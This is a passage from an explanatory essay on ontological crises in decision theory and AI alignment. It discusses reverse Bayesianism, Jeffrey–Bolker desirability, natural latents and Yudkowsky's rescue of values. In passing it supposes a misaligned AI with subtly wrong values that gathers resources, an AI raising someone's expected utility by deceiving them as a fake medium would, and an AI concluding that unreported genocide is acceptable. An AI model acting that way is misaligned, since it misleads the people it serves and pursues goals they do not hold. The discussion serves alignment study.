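| It has its old utilities plus a little noise | High | Some of its built-in precautions may still work |

The danger is greatest in the middle of the range, where the new values are wrong enough to do harm but close enough to the old ones to be mistaken for them. The two reassuring rows are open to dispute. One reader pointed out that parts of an AI could keep working after its main goal had failed, and that one of them, such as a component that managed its memory, might end up directing the rest. Another argued that an AI with almost no influence over its utilities would probably not stay inactive, and might gather resources in case it later gained some influence. If they are right, the spare-change robot's crash is less typical than it seems.

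The point about detection also applies to people, although a bad translation is unlikely to lead them to take over the world. If someone came out of a crisis thinking that a burst pipe mattered more than a death, their friends would notice at once. But someone who came out caring slightly less about promises to the dead might never find out, because they would use their new values to check the result.

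### Discovering new possibilities

Decision theorists have studied a related problem they call growing awareness, in which an agent learns of possibilities it had never considered but doesn't replace its ontology. They ask which of the agent's beliefs and preferences should stay fixed. The best-known answer comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*.

In their framework, a state of the world specifies what each available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are $2^2 = 4$ states. Discovering a third consequence adds new states to the old ones, for a total of $3^2 = 9$. Discovering a third act instead splits each old state in two, according to what the new act would do, for a total of $2^3 = 8$. The corridor fits neither pattern, because its middle place is neither simply an addition nor part of any single old place.

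In ordinary Bayesian learning, ruling out a possibility raises the probabilities of the remaining ones in proportion. In reverse Bayesianism, adding a possibility lowers the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. One of Karni and Vierø's examples is Columbus, who could foresee reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not finding a new continent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he gave the three outcomes he foresaw probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If he then gave finding an unknown continent a probability of 0.3, the other three would fall to 0.28, 0.28 and 0.14.

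One of Karni and Vierø's axioms is that an agent that becomes aware of new consequences still ranks gambles over the old ones exactly as before. Its new utility function therefore adds values for the new consequences without changing the old values. An agent that obeys this axiom can't have an ontological crisis about the old consequences, because Karni and Vierø assume that it can still recognise them and still knows what they are worth.

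The theory also leaves open how big a deal the discovery itself is. If a plan had an expected utility of $E$, and the agent now gives probability $p$ to a new consequence worth $u$, the plan's expected utility becomes $(1-p)E + pu$. The discovery has therefore changed it by

$$p\,(u - E).$$

The possible continent is good news for Columbus if it is worth more to him than what he already expected from the voyage. But reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine $p$, nor does extending a utility function determine $u$. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that the new probabilities are left undetermined, and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify where an agent's first probabilities should come from either.

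The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that even the claim about ratios is too strong as a general rule. Suppose you see your partner going into your best friend's house after saying that they had to work late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to the two simply being good friends, so the ratio between two old possibilities has changed. Steele and Stefánsson have a similar example in which old possibilities merely split. You think for the first time about how difficult the language in a film might be, and because you know the cinema owner has simple tastes, you become more confident that tonight's film is a thriller than a comedy.

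A defender of the rule could divide each example into two stages, so that awareness first grows without changing the ratios and separate learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, since nothing happens between the stages that could prompt the second. They conclude that the ratios should stay fixed only when the new possibility is not evidence about the old ones, and that there is no general rule for identifying which beliefs a discovery leaves unchanged. Discoveries can also eliminate old possibilities, as the oxygen theory eliminated phlogiston. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the original model to allow for this.

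In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that if you expect only to become more aware, you shouldn't also expect your preference between two options to change. Someone who prefers the beach to staying at home, but expects to prefer staying at home once they know more about what the weather could do, would pay now to stop themselves from acting on better information later, which seems irrational. By the same reasoning, a woman who expects a neuroscience course to make her care less about visiting her brother should either care less already or doubt the prediction.

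But the principle does not cover experiences that transform a person's fundamental values. Steele and Stefánsson mention hallucinogenic drugs as a possible example, and a crisis like the physics reader's may well be another. Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic values as given, so their principle is of little help to someone who no longer knows what those values are.

*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) comes closer to the problem of translation because it lets the agent's description of outcomes change as well as its description of states. If an outcome survives the change, its utility $U$ becomes $aU + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $a$ is positive, so the ratios between impacts stay the same. For Maria, having to give the spoons instead of the vase was a loss of 3, and having to give the cheque would have been a loss of 5. After a change of awareness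 the losses might be 6 and 10, but the ratio would still be 3 to 5.

The rule applies only to outcomes that appear in both descriptions. If just two do, it preserves which of them is better and nothing else, and if none do, it doesn't constrain the new utilities. No outcome would appear in both for someone who replaced every item in their ontology with particles. Maria's losses keep their proportions only if she still recognises "my sister gets the vase" as an outcome after learning what vases and sisters consist of.

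## Attaching values to high-level concepts

De Blanc's translation map repairs a utility function after the agent's ontology changes. Another approach is to avoid the need for repair by tying values to high-level concepts, which can stay the same while physicists revise the underlying theory. If Maria had always valued vases and sisters, rather than whatever her best theory says they consist of, she would have no trouble recognising "my sister gets the vase" after a chemistry course.

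### Utility over complete physical worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, and its utility function gives each configuration a number that a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy.

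An agent of this kind has to define everything it cares about in terms of the universe's basic components. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty and consciousness, its utility function must contain detectors for both that work on descriptions of quarks. If physicists then replace quarks with something else in their theories, the detectors have no input.

Demski also thinks that requiring a utility function to be computable by a program excludes some reasonable preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility for pushing a button on any day it chooses, and −10 if it never pushes it. We can write each possible history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the push and a 0 on every other day. A program can search the string for a 1, but if every digit is 0, it will search forever and never output −10. So no program can compute this utility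 function, even though the preference is easy to understand. Someone who wants to call an old friend one day, and would be sorry never to have done it, has roughly this kind of preference.

### Desirability without worlds

Demski prefers a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. In it, an agent has both beliefs and desires about propositions, such as "it will rain on Saturday". The framework doesn't need complete worlds, which would be propositions detailed enough to settle everything, and its axioms rule them out by assuming that every proposition can be divided further. Tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, since the agent infers all of them from its experience.

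Suppose a proposition $p$ can come true in several mutually exclusive ways, $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ Its desirability, in the formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives, is

$$Des(p) = \sum_i Des(p_i)\,P(p_i \mid p),$$

where $P(p_i \mid p)$ is the probability of $p_i$ if $p$ is true. Say that Anna's brother may emigrate. If he does, there is a 75 per cent chance that he will visit every summer, which Anna rates at −2, and a 25 per cent chance that he will never come back, which she rates at −10. The desirability of his emigrating is

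$$0.75 \times (-2) + 0.25 \times (-10) = -4.$$

This value lies between −10 and −2, as the framework's averaging rule requires. If two propositions can't both be true, the value of "one or the other" can't be higher than both their values or lower than both. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* illustrates the rule with two museums. Someone who would rather see the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty should rank "I'll see one of the two" in between.

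Jeffrey's theory allows −2 and −10 to be averages themselves, whereas many other theories require them to be the utilities of final outcomes. The summer visits might go well, which Anna rates at 1, or badly, which she rates at −5. If these are equally likely, they average −2, so the emigration is still worth −4. Anna can stop dividing outcomes into more specific ones wherever she likes, and never has to describe them in terms of atoms.

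These numbers are also close to judgements of impact. A reader of *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* points out that Jeffrey often set the desirability of a certainty at zero. The desirability of any other proposition then measures how good or bad it would be to learn that it is true. If Anna thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her brother will leave, and his leaving is worth −4, then his staying must be worth +1, because $0.2 \times (-4) + 0.8 \times 1 = 0$. She would take news that he is leaving as a blow and news that he is staying as a mild relief. If she had been certain that he would leave, the announcement would be worth 0, which fits Turner's supernova example. Jeffrey also treats a person's own future actions as propositions with probabilities, so the scores depend on what Anna expects herself to do rather than on the best plan open to her. Turner made the same adjustment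 to the attainable-utility account.

### What averaging implies about particles

The averaging rule limits what Anna can consistently think once she learns some neuroscience. Suppose she rates "my brother and I go on loving each other" at 8, and comes to believe that this can be true only through one of two patterns of brain activity. Pattern A has a probability of 0.6 and pattern B a probability of 0.4. Her ratings $a$ and $b$ for the patterns must then satisfy

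$$0.6a + 0.4b = 8.$$

She could rate both patterns at 8, or A at 10 and B at 5, but she can't rate love at 8 and both patterns at 0. The physics reader makes this mistake if he thinks that love would be wonderful, that it could only be an arrangement of particles, and that no arrangement of particles would be better than another. The rule doesn't determine which of these opinions he should give up. He could become consistent by raising his rating of the particles or by lowering his rating of love.

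In Jeffrey's theory, an agent has no preferences about propositions it considers impossible. For someone who is certain that there are no ghosts, "the ghosts are happy" therefore has no desirability, which is not the same as a desirability of zero. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* counts this as an advantage over the older theory of the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage's agents must have preferences even about acts they think absurd, such as one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

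Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. Readers who examined their own thinking disagreed about this. One reported considering how likely various outcomes are, then how good they are, and combining the two, which is closer to the standard theory. Another, choosing between a video game, work and the piano, found no separation between beliefs and values.

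### Kosoy's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, agrees with Demski that a utility function over physical worlds leads to ontological crises, because the agent has to change the function's domain whenever it adopts a better theory of physics. But in a review below *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy writes that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers "some hint of a solution at best". A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirabilities. It would also include a proof that an agent following these rules behaves well. Demski hopes to get all this from logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or disproving them, but Kosoy does not think he has shown that it will work.

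Anna's case supports Kosoy. The averaging rule restricts her ratings of the two brain patterns, but she can't use it to work out which patterns are ways of loving her brother. She had to know that already to apply the rule, and someone in an ontological crisis doesn't know it.

Kosoy is also unconvinced by Demski's treatment of the button. Demski argues that the agent doesn't need to inspect an endless history, because it only needs a probability that it will ever push, which it can update each day. If it starts with an even chance of ever pushing, made up of 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second, and so on, its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a push and −6 after two. All of these are easy to compute. In Kosoy's counterexample, someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent pushes the button on the day the program halts, if it ever does.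 The agent can compute the probability that it pushes by any given day, but not the probability that it ever pushes, because that depends on what share of all programs eventually halt, which no computer can calculate. So evaluating propositions instead of worlds doesn't always make an agent's values computable.

Kosoy prefers to keep the utility function and define it over the everyday ontology. The agent can still learn physics, but as a more detailed account of how everyday things behave. Each fine-grained state $z$ belongs to some everyday state $f(z)$, and its utility is $U(f(z))$. The spare-change robot might learn that some coins are steel and that a magnet will pull them out from under the fridge. Its predictions would improve, and its goal would still be about coins. Because the robot built its detailed model on top of the everyday one, it has a match between them from the start,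 whereas de Blanc's agent has to search for a match between two finished models.

This resembles what Dai says people do when they add some physics to an everyday model, and it has a similar weakness. It assumes that every fine-grained state belongs to an everyday state. If physics allows a person to exist in many copies, and the everyday model has no state for that, $f$ and the utility are both undefined.

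Demski also objected that people don't have just one everyday ontology. A classical economist and a hippie divide up the world differently, and someone who finds both ontologies compelling can't just average them. They have to do some philosophy to work out how the values in one relate to the values in the other, and Demski sees no reason to assume that they will ever finish. Kosoy agreed that people are like this but doubted that any mathematical principle could settle the question for them. Kosoy would treat human preferences as partly incoherent and liable to change, and let an AI learn how they change in the same way it learns other facts.

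### Values that refer to nothing

Keeping the everyday ontology works best if the things in it exist. Wentworth observes in *The Pointers Problem* that people infer most of what they value rather than observing it directly. For example, they infer another person's happiness from a smile, which might be a grimace. Yet they want the happiness to be real, even when they will never find out whether it is. Someone may hope that a neighbour who went missing ten years ago is living contentedly somewhere. Human values therefore depend on latent variables in a person's model of the world, and some of those variables may not correspond to anything in the world itself.

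Suppose Rosa believes that her grandmother's ghost lives in her house. She assigns a value of 10 to the ghost being happy and 0 to it being unhappy, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is happy. A helper who wants to look after Rosa's interests could try to protect her expected utility as she would estimate it, which is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. A fake medium could raise her probability to 95 per cent, and so her expected utility to 9.5. By this measure, the medium would have done her 3.5 points of good. An honest friend who lowered her probability to 30 per cent, by showing her that the humming she took as a sign of the ghost's happiness came from the boiler, would have done her 3 points of harm.

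The same thing can happen without ghosts. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. People give low ranks to worlds whose pictures show mass graves, but miss the killings in worlds where nobody photographed them. The AI may conclude that people don't mind genocide as long as it goes unreported.

Protecting Rosa's actual utility, which depends on how the ghost really is, would remove the reason to hire a fake medium. But Wentworth, in a comment on TurnTrout's essay, asks what that utility could mean when there is no ghost. No action makes a non-existent ghost happier or sadder, so Rosa's utility is undefined whether the helper lights incense or sells the house. Under the attainable-utility formula, the helper compares the best results of different plans, but here there are no results to compare.

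An AI faces the same difficulty when choosing a model. It will make bad predictions if it plans with Rosa's model of the world, because that model includes a ghost. But if it plans with its own, more accurate model, her utility function will be missing one of its inputs.

Some readers thought the ghost example less troubling than it looks, because most of Rosa's motives, such as protecting her family, don't depend on the ghost. Even when she lights incense, she may do it partly because she likes the smell or because her neighbours do it. Demski's own version of the example is harder, because far more depends on the ghosts. In that version, people say they should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives because this pleases their ancestors' ghosts. If they stopped believing in ghosts, they would surely find *some* way to go on. But they might not trust their first reaction, and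 might want time and help to think about it. An AI that predicted their reaction and acted on the prediction would be making a decision that they might have wanted to make carefully themselves.

Demski also suggests that an AI could avoid both deception and undefined values by using whatever model people would, by their own standards, expect to most accurately track what they care about. For example, people talk about depression as one underlying condition, but many psychologists think it may be a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI that understood those problems in detail might have no single variable for depression. It shouldn't restrict itself to people's cruder model or aim to *convince* them that they are no longer depressed. Demski notes that people can recognise when someone else understands a thing better than they do. Most of us would trust an outstanding psychiatrist's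 judgement of how depressed we are over our own.

This seems a good answer for depression, where there is something to track. Rosa could also defer to someone who knew more about noises in old houses, but after that person told her there was no ghost, she would still have to decide what to do about the incense.

### When two ontologies share a concept

Wentworth contrasts the ghost with a tree. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern that trees have in common and learn something about one tree by examining another. The conditions of mediation and redundancy, which temperature nearly satisfies, are an attempt to define what makes a concept shareable in this way.

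Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a die with an unknown bias. Suppose two people watch 1,000 rolls and split them into the first 500 and the last 500. Either half gives about the same estimate of the bias, so redundancy nearly holds. Someone who knows the bias can't predict the second half any better by looking at the first, so mediation holds too. Now suppose one of the watchers thinks the die has a weight inside it and the other thinks it belongs to a spirit who likes sixes. If they make the same predictions, and each explanation accounts for everything the two halves have in common, then how much the spirit likes sixes must contain the same information about the bias as where the weight is.

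A concept carries over into every such ontology if it can be inferred from either part of the world alone, even if it doesn't explain everything the parts share. In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. "The side this coin favours" is a crude concept, since it doesn't distinguish a coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time from one that always does. But Carol can usually tell from one batch of flips which side will come up more often in the other, with an average remaining uncertainty of about 0.06 bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit. Their theorem guarantees that someone who thinks only in terms of exact biases can recover Carol's concept with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

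Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose chance of heads is within about 3 percentage points of 50 per cent, which make up roughly 6 per cent of the coins Carol considers possible. A crude everyday concept may likewise carry over clearly in most cases and leave a few borderline ones unsettled.

The guarantee assumes that the users of the two ontologies make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts. Many pairs of parts have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be worked out with certainty from either part and the parts are independent given that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to extend the result by showing that a strict natural latent exists wherever a looser, probabilistic one does. They later found a fatal flaw in their proof and list the problem as open.

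The main theorem does not depend on that proof, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* derives it by a second, shorter route. Critics worry more about how well it describes real concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that this line of research has too few worked examples and connects the mathematics only loosely to different kinds of concept. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat has a rival theory with similar aims, called condensation. Its main claim, according to *Elementary condensation*, is roughly that any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will agree on which concepts the data contains.

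None of this mathematics is about human values, so a good translation may not preserve what someone values. Suppose Rosa infers the mood of her grandmother's ghost from humming in the attic and on the landing, and the boiler causes both. Her variable then translates very well. "Grandmother is content" becomes "the boiler is running", and Rosa can predict the noises exactly as before. But she wouldn't want to transfer her love for her grandmother to a boiler. She valued her grandmother's presence, which her model added to the pattern of noises, and the translation preserves only the pattern.

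To apply the theorem to love or kindness, one would therefore have to assume that people value the pattern itself. This seems more plausible for Anna, whose evidence of her brother's love is years of letters, visits and phone calls. But if she learned that he had done all of this without any feeling for her, she would think she had lost something, even if the letters kept coming.

### Concepts as tools

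In a comment on TurnTrout's essay, Kaj Sotala argues that people form concepts because those concepts are useful. This view suggests a different test for a translation, whether the new concept serves the same purpose as the old one. Sotala draws on an earlier paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, which argues that evolution should favour animals that group together situations that are similarly useful for getting rewards.

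Sotala's historical example is the ownership of land. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land "to an indefinite extent, upwards", but in practice people thought of land as a two-dimensional area. When aeroplanes arrived, people had to decide how high property went. If ownership had no upper limit, a pilot would need permission from everyone whose land lay under the route, whereas if it stopped at some height, the air above would be free to use. People had not needed to choose between these two versions of ownership before, because both had the same implications for fences, trees and trespassing neighbours.

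Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Justice William Douglas wrote that otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless trespass suits, and that "common sense revolts at the idea". Sotala guesses that the reasoning was roughly that a plane high enough up does the landowner no harm, that getting permission from every owner would make flying impossibly difficult, and that nobody could have enforced a ban before radar anyway. The attainable-utility account leads to the same conclusion, since a plane far overhead doesn't limit what a farmer can do with the field. But the landowners in the 1946 case were chicken farmers whose birds panicked and died when military planes flew just above the barn, and the court held that flights so low and frequent did take something from them.

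The example works well because judges and legislators had to revise only one concept. They could consult many others that the aeroplane hadn't affected, such as harm, convenience and the cost of enforcement. Anna might decide between two meanings of "love" in the same way if she still knew what she thought about loyalty, company and grief. Turner's difficulty with the method was that it has less to offer someone who has lost all of these at once. Sotala's answer was that core feelings such as safety survive most crises, which would give such a person something to start from.

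Sotala adds that people often come to value the concepts they first used as tools, so they cannot simply discard them and work out new ones from their basic needs. A child whose parents praise her for sharing her toys will eventually want to share them even without praise. Anna may have first loved her brother because he made her feel safe. A good lock and a friendly neighbour might now do that more reliably, but she would not regard them as a translation of her brother. Sotala has since come to suspect that people never fully adopt such values as basic, and would revise them if they became convinced that something else met their deeper needs better. That may be true of the athlete who finds a new identity after sport. It is harder to believe of Anna, who could accept that the lock and the neighbour would make her feel safer and still want her brother to stay.

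## Whether one should go on valuing what turns out to have parts

Anna may go on loving her brother whatever she learns about brains, but that would not show that she should. Yudkowsky's Arbital essay is about what she ought to do. He calls his answer "rescuing the utility function" and compares it to the old rule that a new theory in astronomy should "save the phenomena". Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise and set. Similarly, Yudkowsky thinks that merely discovering that a thing has parts should not change how people value it, though other considerations may.

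### The people who valued warmth

The people in Yudkowsky's example value warmth for its own sake. They want the world outside them to be warm, just as we want our friends to be happy and not merely to seem so. When scientists first propose that heat is disordered motion, these people picture particles bumping into each other, but however fast they imagine the particles moving, they feel no warmth. So they reject the theory, but the scientists later prove it.

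Some people are horrified to learn that hot water is made of fast-moving particles. They conclude that there is no heat, only particles without a temperature, and that the water's warmth is an illusion the particles produce through the nerves. Others conclude that heat has existed all along and consists of moving particles. They decide to imagine warmth whenever they think of such particles, so that their feelings match the better theory.

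Yudkowsky attributes the missing feeling to the mind's native representation, a built-in picture of the world to which emotions attach without training. Warmth and colour are basic in this picture. Particles are an abstraction that people learn later, so no emotion comes with them. A student who imagines neurons firing may therefore feel nothing because of how emotions work, and the lack of feeling is not evidence about whether the neurons' activity matters.

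Yudkowsky starts from people who already value warmth and asks whether the physics gives them a reason to stop. His rescue does not use the warm feeling as evidence that warmth is valuable. If it did, the same explanation might undermine it. Built-in wiring would explain why people feel something for warmth as well as why they feel nothing for particles, so neither reaction would look like good evidence of what is valuable.

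One reader of the essay suggested that heat as people experience it is the basic thing, and that disordered motion is only a model with limited uses. They found it odd that theories keep changing while the native representation stays the same. But a representation can be wrong even if it never changes. The Sun still seems to travel across the sky, even to astronomers. Yudkowsky advises someone who learns otherwise to transfer their feelings to the enormous glowing object that astronomers describe, rather than decide that there is no Sun.

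Imagining warmth alongside particles may still feel like a trick one plays on oneself, and it would be one if heat and motion were two things. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Heat vs. Motion*, in the online collection Read the Sequences, describes two ways to understand the statement that where there is heat, there is motion. It could be a bridging law, meaning that motion brings a separate substance called heat into existence. Or heat and motion could be the same thing under two names, like the morning star and the evening star. The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the principle of the ideal heat engine in 1824 while thinking of heat as a fluid, so a person can know a great deal about heat without knowing that it is motion.

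People find it easier to accept that two things are one when they can follow the details. For example, heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one is fast particles bumping into slow ones and passing on some of their speed. Anyone can see how threads make up a sock. Nobody can yet picture how neurons add up to love, so valuing the neurons' activity may feel like self-deception even if love consists of that activity. Yudkowsky thinks the case for rescue is just as good when the connection is too complicated to picture. That seems right as long as the connection exists, but Anna, unlike the wearer of a sock, has to take its existence partly on trust.

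### The hidden premise

Despair over the absence of basic heat rests on a claim about value as well as on physics. In steps, the argument is:

1. The universe contains no basic heat.
2. Only basic heat could be valuable.
3. So nothing in the universe has the value that people saw in heat.

Yudkowsky's main argument against the second step is that people have no right to expect the lowest level of physics to match a picture they were born with. By that standard, almost any universe would disappoint them.

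This argument isn't conclusive, because a standard can be impossible to meet and still be the right one. A better argument, which Yudkowsky makes about rightness, is that people did not hold the standard to begin with. A hunter-gatherer who has never debated ethics has no opinion about whether rightness must be a basic property of the universe. Similarly, someone who loves a warm evening has usually never considered whether warmth has parts. The second premise therefore adds a requirement to the original value, and anyone who adds it should justify it.

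A defender of the premise might say that the dispute is really about the word. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* describes metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers tacitly negotiate how to use a term while apparently arguing about something else. They may mean different things by the term and still genuinely disagree. Two people who accept the same physics but argue over whether heat "really" exists could well be negotiating how to use the word "heat", which one of them may want to reserve for something basic.

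Agreeing on a definition would not settle what to value, though. If everyone agreed that nothing counts as "heat" unless it is basic, the bath would still have whatever it had before, under some other name, and people would still have to decide whether they wanted more of it.

### Three agents

Yudkowsky compares three agents, which for convenience can have names:

| Agent | Attitude to warmth | Content with that attitude? |
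|---|---|---|
| Confused | Has feelings about warmth but can't connect them to particles | No |
| Indifferent | Has no feelings about warmth at all | Yes |
| Reconciled | Feels about disordered motion as people once felt about warmth | Yes |

If $h$ is the amount of heat in the world, the indifferent agent's utility function could be $U(h) = 0$ and the reconciled agent's $U(h) = h$. Both are defined for every amount of heat, neither leads to circular preferences, and nobody could exploit either agent through a series of trades. The same is true of $U(h) = -h$, the utility function of an agent that hates heat, so the confused agent can't use consistency to decide what to become.

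Arguments won't move the two contented agents. The indifferent agent would react to praise of warmth as most people would to praise of paperclips, and the reconciled agent is unmoved by advice to throw its values away. Yudkowsky therefore addresses the confused agent, the only one with a decision to make. He appeals to its existing intuitions, including the thought that it isn't very sensible to end up valuing nothing.

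This appeal adds something that consistency lacks, because it draws on concerns the confused agent still has, however badly organised. The agent can predict that it would let the fires go out if it became indifferent and keep them burning if it became reconciled. If it still cares whether they burn, it has a reason to choose reconciliation. A doubter could object that this assumes the fires are warm in the sense that matters, which is what the agent is unsure of. But if nothing matters at all, the agent loses nothing by keeping them lit. If only warmth is in doubt, the fuel may have better uses, and the agent has to weigh those against the chance that warmth matters.

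Human beings can't rewrite their own minds, so they never fully become either of the contented agents. A person who decides that nothing matters becomes a confused agent with indifference as its ideal. Yudkowsky thinks this may be lucky, because such a person still has the old feelings and can "snap out of it". (Someone who has accepted the rescue can presumably slip back into confusion for the same reason.)

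### Whether the argument is circular

The advice that people *should* rescue their values depends on the concept of "should", which Yudkowsky thinks may itself need rescuing. Many people who come across the theory are attracted to the idea that rightness is a basic property of the universe, and that any intelligent being who knew about it would feel compelled to act rightly. If there is no such property, someone might conclude that there is nothing they should do, and so no reason to rescue anything.

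Yudkowsky answers that the argument begins with "should" in its ordinary, unexamined sense, which the confused agent already has. After the rescue, the agent has a clearer concept of what it should do, and the rescue still looks right by that concept. He admits that one could call this circular, but says one could equally call it self-consistent.

Self-consistency doesn't count for much here, because an agent that had thrown out "should" altogether would also look back and find nothing wrong with having done so. The case for rescue therefore depends on the confused agent's intuitions, and Yudkowsky's loop shows only that the agent wouldn't later regret acting on them.

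One asymmetry favours him, which is that someone who has discarded "should" can't tell anyone else that they should discard it. They can only describe what they have done, so complete nihilism gives nobody a reason to adopt it. This doesn't make nihilism false, and the argument doesn't work against someone who keeps "should" and drops only warmth.

Yudkowsky also suggests imagining that you had always known the truth and that nobody had ever told you to panic about it. A child who grew up knowing that heat is disordered motion would probably enjoy a warm evening as much as anyone. This exercise is a good way to find out how much of one's distress comes from the shock of learning something late, but it is less reliable as a test of whether an attitude is correct, since people have grown up accepting slavery without distress.

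### Chili peppers and fireplaces

The warmth example is simple because heat corresponds closely to a single physical thing. Yudkowsky makes it harder by supposing that people had always counted the heat of chili peppers as warmth too. Fires warm a room by speeding up its particles, whereas capsaicin, a chemical in chilies, sets off some of the same nerve endings without making anything hotter.

Yudkowsky's default rule is that if a valued thing turns out to consist of something else, that something inherits its value. Under this rule, there are two kinds of valuable warm thing, one in the fireplace and one in the stew. But he allows that the discovery might also change how people feel about chilies. It would then no longer be obvious which physical things should inherit the value of warmth, so rescuing that value would be more complicated.

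These people wanted the world to be warm and would not have settled for a sensation. If they tried to reunite the two kinds of heat by valuing the nerve response that both produce, they would replace their old value with a different one.

The choice affects how big a deal an event is. Suppose a village gets 10 units of value a year from warmth, 6 from its fires and 4 from its chilies, then a blight destroys the chili crop. If both kinds of heat keep their value, the blight has an impact of −4. If only disordered motion keeps its value, the impact is 0, apart from the loss of flavour and income. The villagers agree about the physics and what the blight did, but they could reasonably disagree about whether to mourn the loss. Anna has the same kind of problem with the surges and the standing disposition that she used to call by one name.

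### Dai's case for taking nihilism seriously

Dai doubts that every such problem has a good answer, because people who dislike arbitrariness will accept a translation only if some principle favours it, and a patchwork of evolved models may not supply one. People would then be right to reject every available translation as arbitrary, and their despair would not be a mistake that clearer thinking could correct.

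The spare-change robot is a concrete example of this possibility, since its designer made no provision for particle physics. People were shaped by evolution, which does not plan ahead or aim at their welfare, so they may not do much better than the robot. Dai also points out that Yudkowsky worries about AIs going badly wrong in an ontological crisis, and asks why he should be so confident that human morality will still look normal after one.

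Dai does not claim that nihilism is true. It may be too early to despair, and there might even be one general method for moving from any ontology to any other. But the warmth example can't rule out Dai's pessimistic possibility, because Yudkowsky chose it for its unusually clear match between the everyday concept and the physics.

*Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* adds that when people judge cases far outside their experience, they may give an essentially random answer instead of admitting that they don't know. A careful rescue would then preserve these random answers along with the values.

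The other difficulty is that some values may not be in anything like a utility function. People also act on rules, habits, and roles such as "academic" or "environmentalist". An environmentalist might refuse to fly because environmentalists don't fly, without ever having scored the outcomes. If this person carries over only the part of their mind that scores outcomes, they may no longer refuse. Dai is not sure it is safe to assume that this part already holds all our real values, and one commenter thought the assumption was almost always wrong in ways that matter.

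Yudkowsky agrees that humans don't strictly have utility functions. He would still work out some reasonably coherent preferences from their inconsistent motives, since the alternative is to conclude that nobody wants anything. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle whether the environmentalist's refusal is one of those preferences or one of the inconsistencies.

### Too many answers

A commenter on Dai's essay replied that the problem is underdetermined, meaning that it has several acceptable answers, rather than overdetermined, meaning that no answer can meet all the requirements. Suppose we require only that the robot, after its upgrade, still collects change in the house it was built for. Many goals about particles would satisfy this. They would give the same result for the coins under the sofa, but different results for melted coins, foreign coins and perfect forgeries. Adding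 requirements would rule out some of these goals, but the commenter saw no reason to expect it to rule out all of them, unless we also required the translation to be unique.

This shows fairly exactly where the commenter disagrees with Dai. Leaving uniqueness aside, nihilism would follow if no translation met the requirements, but the commenter argues that many do. Someone who can't stand arbitrariness will accept a translation only if it is the only one that meets them, and so may reject them all even when there are thousands. Their nihilism comes from demanding a unique answer, not from the physics.

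People usually accept some arbitrariness elsewhere. A country that sets its voting age at 18 could defend 17 or 19 about as well, and it would be foolish to abolish the voting age for that reason. But a country can settle the age by law, and not much depends on the exact number. The dislike of arbitrariness is more understandable when two people translate a value differently, a life depends on the difference, and neither can give the other a reason to switch.

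One compromise would be to trust a judgement when every translation in $T$ supports it. Tom can't decide whether love is a surge or a disposition, but he would still be sure that a burst pipe is bad news, because it is bad on both translations. Only the offer of a year abroad would have no settled impact. Most everyday events would keep roughly the impact they had, so this compromise would be far from nihilism. However, the translations would probably disagree most about the strange futures that worry Dai, so more judgements could become unsettled as those futures arrived.

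The commenter's reply also assumes that the robot should go on collecting change, which a nihilist would question. The function that gives every arrangement of particles a value of zero is well defined, and it is missing from $T$ only because we required the robot to go on collecting change. The reply therefore can't replace Yudkowsky's argument for keeping our ordinary judgements, because it only gives us reason to think that we can keep them if we want to.

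Another commenter described a method for constructing a translation, similar to Kosoy's matching of fine-grained states to everyday ones. Here a person's senses and brain do the matching by turning the physical world into an everyday picture, which the person then values. In a sense, our values have always applied to particles. But senses and brains make mistakes. A thirsty traveller who sees a mirage has a lake in their everyday picture, so this translation would give the hot air the value of a lake. Correcting this requires some way to tell which parts of the picture stand for something real.

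### Not basic and not real

Yudkowsky uses the mirage himself in Read the Sequences' *Explaining vs. Explaining Away*. A full explanation of why you believe you are wearing socks will include the socks, but a full explanation of why the traveller sees a lake will not include a lake. The essay responds to John Keats's complaint in the poem *Lamia* that science would empty the mines of gnomes and "unweave a rainbow". Scientists explained the rainbow, which still exists, but they explained *away* the gnomes, which never existed. Yudkowsky suspects that when physicists say there are no fundamental rainbows, some people hear that there are no rainbows.

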